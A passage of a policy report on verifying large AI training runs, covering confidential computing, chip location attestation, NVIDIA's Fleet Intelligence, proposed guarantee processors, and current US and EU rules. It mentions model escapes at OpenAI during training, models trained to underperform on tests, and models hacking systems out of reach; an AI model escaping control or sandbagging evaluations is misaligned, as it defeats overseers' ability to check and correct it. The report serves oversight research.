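None of these methods can show which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a required evaluation. According to Heim and colleagues, a host would currently need direct access to the customer's code or data to check either. They reject giving hosts that access because hosts promise to look at customers' data only to keep the machines running or when the law compels them.

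Confidential computing may allow some checks without letting the host read the customer's code or data. Many processors, including NVIDIA's H100, have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or change it. The hardware can sign a statement about which program ran there. To evaluate a model, the developer would load its weights and an agreed test into the sealed area, and the hardware would sign the score together with hashes of the test and the weights. A regulator could then compare the hash of the weights with that of the model the developer released. To check training data, the sealed program might search it for prohibited biological sequences and release only a yes or no.

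When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and researchers had studied the auditing of training less than the auditing of finished models. Scher and Thiergart add that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a state. They also say that evaluators often don't yet know which tests to run or how to draw out everything a model can do, which means a signed score could still come from a poor test.

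Confidential computing would also change the host's part in verification. It is meant to stop the host from seeing the customer's workload, so the host would no longer report its own measurements. Instead, it would supply the machine and perhaps pass on a signed statement, and anyone relying on that statement would be trusting the company that designed the chip and its keys. Even with this technology, a duty on the host to certify training data would not be a local duty.

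### Trade secrets and the power to cut customers off

Developers worried about their trade secrets can take only partial reassurance from the usual reply that hosts already collect most of the data and that power and billing records contain no code. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from computers to recover the design and weights of neural networks. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from a model's internal routing. More detailed measurements might reveal more, which is a reason to prefer coarse ones where they suffice, such as a bill to establish the size of a run or a meter for the whole building to identify the workload.

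Governments could misuse the information too. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the United States used its foreign intelligence law to get access to between 42,000 and 43,996 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. They suggest that hosts keep most records to themselves and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Restricting the scheme to the few companies able to train frontier models would spare ordinary customers, but it would do less to reassure foreign developers, whose secrets another government would most want.

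Cutting off access is a more drastic power, since a host could interrupt months of work because of a mistaken alarm. Some hosts also develop models themselves and might be tempted to disrupt a rival. Heim and colleagues call for formal rules on when a developer may lose access, official channels between hosts and regulators, and a clear division of authority between government and industry. They also mention an appeals process, but don't specify how or how quickly it would work. Given the error rates measured so far, it would be reasonable to let a classifier's alert prompt questions to the customer but not trigger a shutdown by itself. During an investigation, a host could instead limit the customer's chips or pause one workload.

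### Is compute still a good proxy for danger?

Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of a training run is currently a proxy for risk, but they think it is unlikely to remain a sufficient one. Better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. More of the danger may come from further training of an existing model, or from how people use it. Some very large runs may also be safe, if the developer can make a strong argument that they are.

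Heim and colleagues acknowledge much of this, but argue that new abilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that take a great deal of compute to train. A regulator can therefore use the amount of compute as a first filter to find the few customers who deserve a closer look. Heim and colleagues also recommend revising the threshold regularly and adding other signs of risk, such as the type of training data or the model's design. A host can't see those without the customer's help, so each addition makes the regulator more dependent on the developer.

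Lowering the threshold also makes verification harder. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years to catch the same ability. More customers would then exceed the limit, so the host would have to do more identity checks and investigate more false alarms. In the invented accounts above, the 4.7 million unexplained chip-hours would also become enough to hide a forbidden run.

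## What can a chip vendor check after the chips are sold?

A chip vendor's records are most reliable on the day of the sale, and even then the buyer may not be the company that will use the chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate in December 2026 that the company sells to computer makers, which add other companies' components and sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud hosts, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. The hosts then rent the machines to their own customers. When senators asked how restricted chips had reached China, Huang pointed to "our customers' customers' customer", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports.

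A cloud host can meter its machines without the customer's help, but after delivery a chip vendor depends on the new owner to admit an inspector or run software that reports back. Recent smuggling cases show that paperwork and visits can achieve little. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that servers with NVIDIA chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The alleged scheme used false papers and dummy server shells, and the real servers were sent on after the inspections.

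Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA hardware. In the autumn of 2026 Huang said that NVIDIA had counted all its chips there. By 3 December he was telling senators that NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed because it could not inspect some shipments, and that it was investigating possible smuggling. It had found no proof, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. But a regulator who had relied on NVIDIA's count in the autumn would have had to reopen the question within weeks.

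### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A chip can help to prove its own location if it holds a secret key that its owner can't extract.

1. At the factory, the vendor gives each chip a private key and keeps the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
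3. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The conversion relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second. The signal has to go out and come back, so for a round trip of 10 milliseconds the chip can be no farther away than

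300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce the limit from 1,500 km to 1,000 km. Cables also take detours, routers queue messages and the chip needs time to sign, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds may be only 300 km away. A cautious inspector would still use 1,500 km unless they knew the whole route was fibre, because a radio link is faster than fibre.

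Each of these delays makes the chip look farther away than it is, and so does an owner who deliberately slows the reply. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a trusted server, but a slow reply proves very little. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance measured from each server.

Even a crude timing test would have detected the servers in Shanghai if their chips had been answering challenges. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds, while a chip in southern Malaysia easily could. Checking location is harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out a chip across the border.

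The test also fails if the owner can extract the key. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shanghai.

NVIDIA has demonstrated software of this kind. It estimates which country a chip is in from the timing of replies to the company's servers and data from the chip's security features, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which cites Reuters. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing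 and Foster wants the bill to pass, but NVIDIA's demonstration supports his account. A regulator would still want to know how often the method is wrong on real networks, particularly near borders.

### What a passed attestation proves

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity, location or software. In the version NVIDIA describes, a program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. The program sends the signed measurements to an NVIDIA service, which compares them with the values genuine firmware should produce and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it.

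A dummy server shell would fail the check, since it has no chip to sign the measurements. A chip whose owner had replaced the firmware would also fail, which matters for any scheme that relies on firmware to keep records, including Shavit's snapshots of the weights. But a chip with genuine firmware passes the check no matter what program it is running, whether a weather simulation or a forbidden training run.

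As with confidential computing, a regulator has to trust the chip's designer, and here NVIDIA also supplies the expected values and runs the service that compares them. An American agency may be comfortable with that, but a Chinese agency probably wouldn't be, so an agreement between the two countries would need a check that both could accept.

### What does Fleet Intelligence tell NVIDIA?

Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA's monitoring service for data centres. NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for keeping chips working properly and in use, and made it generally available for free in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on each server. The program records power, temperature, how busy the chips are, memory traffic, the state of the connections between chips, errors and software versions, and streams the readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It can't change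 anything on the server. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

NVIDIA announced its requirement for foreign "neoclouds" (specialist AI clouds) on 30 November 2026. It said that customers can use the tool in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia already had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips.

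NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start or how it would check locations during audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, and TechRadar found no stated penalty for refusing. The requirement also doesn't apply to hosts in the United States, so it wouldn't cover a run at Colossus 2.

It is also unclear how much verified location data NVIDIA receives. Tom's Hardware reports that the company doesn't automatically get location data from every customer who uses the software. In the user guide, a new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer places it in a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country. If that is the only record of location, it is whatever the host typed. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), drawing on The Register, describes a stronger system, in which the hardware certificate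 signs all the readings, including the network delay. But NVIDIA's technical post mentions signatures only for the integrity check. If only the integrity measurements are signed, a host that controls the server might be able to falsify the other readings.

Besides location, the readings might let NVIDIA classify workloads at many hosts at once, because they overlap with the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used to distinguish training from other work. A developer that divides a run among three hosts may look like a medium-sized customer to each of them. A vendor with readings from all three could see the total if the hosts told it which machines each developer had rented. These uses are inferred from the data. NVIDIA presents the service as a maintenance tool and says the customer manages the data.

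For now, the tool is mainly used for export control, and a chip's location reveals little about whether a run is safe. During the escapes at OpenAI in 2026, a perfect location check could have shown every chip where it belonged. Location also doesn't establish who is using the chip, because, as TecnoAndroid notes, a company can rent computing abroad without importing any components. The US government's November 2026 rule on remote access addresses that gap by requiring customer checks, which a host is better placed to carry out than a vendor.

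### A processor that watches the AI chip

Hardware could provide evidence about the training run itself only if it observed the computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction, as well as part of the chip's internal state.

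In the example run of about 10²⁶ FLOP on 12,288 chips, each guarantee processor would count about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations on its own chip. The processors would exchange signed counts and combine them into one signed statement, for example that the run used less than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator could check the signature without learning the exact total or seeing any code.

The same hardware could support claims about several other properties a regulator might want verified. The entries for Fleet Intelligence below are inferences from the data it collects. The entries for the proposed hardware follow Petrie and colleagues, except those on the customer and the training data, which are also inferences.

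| Property | Fleet Intelligence | Proposed guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | The company that enrolled the machine | The holder of a licence, if the rules require one |
| Where the chips are | An estimate, or the customer's own label | An approximate location |
| Total compute | How busy each chip was | A signed upper limit for the run |
| Kind of workload | Clues from power and chip activity | The type of model and training method |
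| Training data | Nothing | Perhaps a hash of the data that entered the chip |
| Tests during training | Nothing | That an agreed automatic test ran, and its result |
| Containment of the model | Nothing | That the weights left only in encrypted form |
| No undeclared runs | Nothing about chips outside the service | No large run on these chips, but nothing about others |

Encryption would make stolen weights useless, but a model can misbehave over the internet without its weights being moved. A signed test result can also mislead if the developer has trained the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem, and add that it would also be hard, without exposing the developer's secrets, to verify that no such training took place.

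The processor could also enforce rules. It might halt a large run that lacks a valid licence, or stop training when a model exceeds an agreed score on a test of dangerous abilities. The chip's owner alone, or a group of states acting together, could set those rules. The vendor would then be responsible only for building a device that works as specified, while somebody else decided what it should check.

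The chip needs very strong security because its owner keeps it in its own building and may be a government. The enclosure must detect any attempt to open it and respond by erasing the keys. It could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Everyone who relies on the design would have to be able to inspect it. They would also need to monitor the factories that make the enclosures and processors, since a saboteur could add a weakness before the enclosure is sealed.

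Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, and in 2025 they thought engineers could develop the main components "in the coming years". They expected early versions to offer weaker security and simpler rules. There is no sound basis for a more exact date, and the price is just as uncertain. If an AI chip costs $40,000, every 1% that the device adds to the price comes to $400 a chip, or about $4.9 million for the example run. Most of that money would buy hardware that later runs could also use, so charging it all to one run would overstate the cost. These figures don't include the cost of any loss of speed.

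### Back doors and lost sales

A back door is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. It addressed the concern again that December, as PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* noted, when it introduced its monitoring service and said that its chips contain no back doors, tracking hardware or kill switches.

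That position is consistent with Fleet Intelligence, which estimates location through a software agent that the customer installs. Anyone can read the agent's code to see what it sends, and the service can't switch a chip off, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Jacobs also thought the tool would do little against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. The November requirement removes that choice for some hosts, but it also weakens NVIDIA's reply to foreign buyers, which had relied partly on the tool being optional. The agent's published code also doesn't show a suspicious buyer what the chip's own firmware does.

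The problem is more serious with the guarantee processor because it is meant to be able to stop a chip. Petrie and colleagues keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but they also suggest that chips should stop working without a firmware update about every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then disable chips by withholding one. An open design would let buyers see that this power exists, and shared control could stop one government from using it alone, but neither would help a buyer who distrusts everyone who shares control.

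Such a power is also indiscriminate, because a missing update stops whatever the chip is doing, whether that is a forbidden run, a hospital's image analysis or another customer's legitimate training. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of compute would spare most users, provided that the processor can measure it reliably. NVIDIA can already penalize a company by refusing to sell it more chips, as it did with Megaspeed, but this doesn't stop a run already under way.

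Vendors also have a commercial objection, because buyers who dislike monitoring may choose a rival's chips. The regulator would then lose its check on those buyers. NVIDIA can impose unwelcome terms while its chips are scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has removed half of the Asian companies on its list of approved buyers and told cloud companies to keep at least 51% of their computing services with customers outside China. A smaller vendor would have less leverage. A law that covered every vendor in a country would prevent them from competing with one another by selling unmonitored chips, but it wouldn't reach foreign competitors. Vendors would also still be checking on companies whose orders they depend on.

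Chips already in use are the hardest to cover. Fleet Intelligence works on NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but its attestation works only on the two newer generations. A guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure would come mainly with new chips. If every chip sold after a certain date had one, and the world's total computing power doubled each year, chips sold before then would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. But Colossus 2 alone already has enough chips for about nine training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. Until those chips wear out, a regulator who wanted to rule out a large secret run on them would have to rely on physical inspections and the hosts' own records.

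## Who has to verify training runs under today's rules and commitments?

As of December 2026, two bodies of law apply to large training runs. Safety rules are meant to prevent dangerous models from harming people, and those in force apply to developers. Export controls are meant to keep advanced computing away from certain countries, above all China, and apply to whoever sells or holds the chips. Export checks may reveal facts useful to safety regulators, such as who is renting a cluster, but a customer can pass every check and still train a dangerous model.

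American policymakers twice tried to extend safety duties to the companies that supply computing power. One attempt lasted less than fifteen months, and the other never became law.

### Two attempts to involve the hosts

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines in one data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is roughly 50,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, counting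 8-bit operations.

The Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry this out. The first, from January 2024, would have required American cloud hosts to check the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The second, from September 2024, would have required quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners. With both sets of reports, the government could have compared the known clusters with the declared runs, a crude start to compute accounting. But the order did not provide for anyone to inspect a run, and neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

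California's SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, according to The National Law Review. Before training such a model, the developer would also have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely.

The bill defined a computing cluster in almost the same words as the executive order, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of an earlier draft. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to record who the customer was and how it paid, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model.

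Most of this was a local duty, and the bill did not ask hosts to judge whether the model was safe.

The larger penalties for developers show that they had primary responsibility. The attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. For a developer whose computing cost $100 million, that would have been up to $10 million and then up to $30 million. A cluster operator's first violation would have carried a maximum penalty of $50,000.

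Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in high-risk settings. Both objections are to using size as a test of danger rather than to giving hosts duties, but California left those duties out when it legislated again a year later.

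### Safety laws for developers

The European Union's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and places it on the market. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

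The Act relies on the provider's notification because, according to its preamble, the provider can know before a training run ends whether the model will cross the threshold. Training takes considerable planning, and the provider has to allocate the computing in advance. This reasoning fits the developer well, but it would also fit a cloud host that had just reserved 12,288 chips for one customer for ninety days. The Act does not require the host to report that reservation.

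The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. From August 2026, the Act allowed the Commission to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the safety laws discussed here, this one gives a public authority the clearest power to inspect a developer's work directly. But evaluating a model would not by itself establish how the developer trained it.

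California's second attempt, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenues above $500 million. According to a California Legislature analysis, they must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general enforces the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation on a $100 million training run.

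Under SB 53, later reinforcement learning and other further training count towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting a run into phases. But the developer calculates the total, and a slightly different estimation method could put the example run in this report below the threshold, since it comes to about 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations, only 1% above. The host's billing records would help check the developer's total, but SB 53 does not require the host to disclose them.

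New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

These laws mostly require disclosure, which is weaker than verification. A published framework describes the developer's intentions, and an incident report depends on the developer noticing the incident and admitting it. Illinois's SB 315 partly addresses this by adding independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that California also passed laws in the autumn of 2026 for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act with independent third-party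 evaluation. In all of these, the developer is the company being examined.

### What have the companies promised?

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring divide into four commitments. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor models during training and use and prevent them from hacking or accessing systems they should not reach. Each is also to have an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

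The commitment to monitor models during training is relevant to verification because the escapes at OpenAI happened during evaluation and training, not after release. But the Accord is voluntary, so it imposes no legal penalty on a company that abandons a commitment. The Accord says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

The Accord also justifies its choice of who bears the duty by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is closer to a principle of fairness than to a comparison of costs. NVIDIA signed the Accord, according to NDTV Profit's report of the signing, but the four commitments concern the models a company trains or deploys, so they do not cover checking what NVIDIA's customers do with its chips.

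Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. So far, these pledges have led to OpenAI's agreements with four organisations and Anthropic's offer to METR, but no regulator can enforce either pledge.

### The export rule of November 2026

For years, US export controls restricted selling advanced chips to Chinese companies but not renting the same chips to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

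The Bureau had begun to narrow this gap before November. In May 2025 it told suppliers that training models for Chinese companies through cloud hosts was a warning sign of possible military uses, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. In January 2026 it set conditions for selling certain chips to China itself. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that a Chinese buyer that rents out those chips must check its own customers, and that the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely. The January rule also requires independent testing in the United States, but only of the chip's performance, not of the models that the buyer trains (Federal Register, 2026).

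The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the sender has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a certain amount of computing to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule as a logical extension of controls on physical shipments, and says the aim is to stop restricted companies from using American chips to train advanced models that could support weapons programmes or cyberattacks.

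#### Counting to 12 million

The threshold is 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the same figure for several products. Four racks of the newer GB300 system, or 288 chips, are already over the line. The 12,288 chips in the example run would exceed it about 55 times.

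This is a small amount of computing for a training run. If 758 H100 chips train with 16-bit numbers at 34% of their peak speed, in ninety days they perform

758 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the Californian one. The rule also counts the computing that customers can use, whether or not they use it for training. It would catch a restricted company that only served a chatbot to users, but it would ignore an enormous training run by an unrestricted one.

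Hosts can't get around the limit simply by dividing the chips between buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centres", which share work over a network. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100 chips to Chinese companies together provide about 12.7 million TPP, although each is well below the threshold on its own.

#### What a seller has to know

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability. A seller can't protect itself by avoiding the question. To show that it lacked knowledge, it must get information on how the host checks its customers, including whether a restricted company directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the host won't or can't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knew, unless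 the seller resolves the problem before shipping.

The seller must keep these records. It must also warn the buyer that any later change to a restricted use will need a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This makes the seller a check on how well the host verifies identities, but the seller sees only the evidence the host chooses to pass on.

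#### The effect on hosts

A host abroad needs a licence if it starts renting enough computing to restricted companies, because the rule counts that change of use as a transfer even if the host buys or moves nothing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even if the host had no part in importing the chips, and there is no exception for data centres abroad that American companies run. Hosts already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

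The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the customer's nationality, because the Bureau considers the risk of smuggling there unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends the Bureau monthly reports.

Checking who owns a customer is difficult but falls within a host's usual work. Other parts of the rule require the host to know more about the workload. Jones Day explains that the restriction also covers an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company. The host can measure how much computing that customer uses, but it can't measure where the finished weights will go. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, provided that they do nothing else. To use this exemption safely,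 a host would have to rely on the customer's word or on some form of workload classification. None of the classification experiments described earlier tried to distinguish recommender systems from other AI models.

Export penalties can be much larger than those under the state safety laws. Civil penalties can reach the greater of about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, according to a legal advisory on Mondaq that predates the rule. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and a company can also lose its right to receive American exports. If 758 chips cost $40,000 each, the shipment would be worth about $30 million and the maximum civil penalty would be about $61 million. SB 53 caps a developer's penalty at $1 million per violation. Hosts and sellers therefore have a stronger financial reason to check for Chinese ownership than California developers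 have to report their safety work accurately, though authorities may seek much less than the maximum under either regime.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but then issued the rule without that legislation. The Bureau also now says that a 2023 restriction already covered exports to a data centre that mainly serves one restricted company, and it urges companies that broke that restriction to report themselves. Some hosts may have relied on the Bureau's earlier advice that renting out computing was not an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

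### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over rented computing. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. NVIDIA has warned customers that the bill could expose them and the company to legal action.

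Similar provisions may instead become law through the annual defence bill, which now includes the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip sales to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added measures on data centres abroad to the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the two acts. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it has not yet passed this one.

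The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement. The check must use feasible techniques and work "to the maximum extent practicable". It could be software, firmware or hardware in the chip, or periodic inspections at the approved site. *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (Infobae, 2026) lists sworn statements by companies as another option, and cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that signals from the chip would be the cheapest.

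The choice of method affects who does the work. A location signal depends mostly on the vendor's design, while an inspection depends on the host letting inspectors in. A sworn statement may be no more reliable than the paperwork smugglers have already forged. The act would not allow anyone to switch off a diverted chip. Representative Bill Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to confirm a licence before connecting.

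A much milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud hosts tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026. The 2024 proposal under Biden's order would have required some such reports.

### Do the rules divide the work by company?

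| Rule or commitment | Aim | Who has the duty | What they must check or disclose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Mainly safety | Developers and cluster owners; hosts under a proposed rule | Runs, tests and clusters; foreign customers | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Safety | Developers; cluster operators | Safety plans and audits; customers' identity and plans to train | Vetoed September 2024 |
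| EU AI Act | Safety | Developers | Compute, tests, risks, security, incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | Safety | Large developers | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety | Large developers | Safety protocols, incidents | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety | Developers | Independent safety audits | Enacted |
| White House Accord | Safety | Companies that signed | Internal controls, external audit | Voluntary |
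| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Safety | Anthropic, OpenAI | Outsiders' access to internal systems | Voluntary |
| Rule on chips for China | Export control | Exporters and Chinese buyers | Identity of remote users | Issued January 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | Export control | Chip sellers; hosts abroad | Customers' ownership, amount and use of computing | In force, open to comment |
| Chip Security Act | Export control | Exporters, in ways Commerce would specify | Location of exported chips | Bill, in the defence package |
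| Remote Access Security Act | Export control | Hosts, if Commerce used its new power | Restricted companies' remote access | Passed by the House only |
| Cloud Security Act | Export control | Nobody; hosts could report voluntarily | Suspected misuse | Introduced June 2026 |

The table suggests a simple pattern in which developers are responsible for safety, hosts for the identity of their customers and vendors for the location of chips. The part about developers is well supported, since every safety law in force applies to them, as do the voluntary commitments.

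For hosts, the pattern holds mainly abroad. The remote-access rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it does not cover data centres inside the United States, as The National Law Review points out. If a Chinese company rented the example run's chips in Texas, the new rule would not apply. Biden's order would have led to identity checks on that customer, but no rule in the table replaces them. Abroad, hosts are responsible for more than checking identity, because the rule also depends on how much computing a customer can use and, in some cases, what the computing is for.

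The pattern is weakest for vendors. The law does not yet require them to verify a chip's location after delivery, and NVIDIA's location checks on foreign hosts are so far its own condition of sale. The law does require information from chip sellers about their customers' customers. This duty also falls on whoever exports the chips, which may be a server maker that didn't design them.

Lawmakers don't seem to have divided these duties by comparing developers, hosts and vendors. The European preamble comes closest to such a comparison, with its point about what a developer can know in advance. The Bureau's stated aim was to close a gap in controls on goods, so it put duties on whoever sells or holds those goods. Judging by the rules and the reasons given for them, hosts and vendors seem to have these duties largely because American export law already covered their chips, rather than because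 anyone judged them best placed to check a training run.

No law in force requires a host or vendor to look for an undeclared run by an American developer in the United States. If such a developer carried out the example run without declaring it, it may have broken SB 53, but the attorney general would first have to find out. The host would have billed the developer for 26.5 million chip-hours, and the vendor would know who bought the chips, but neither has to tell the state. California would probably have to rely on one of the developer's employees to report the run, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

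## Which company does the least-cost principle choose?

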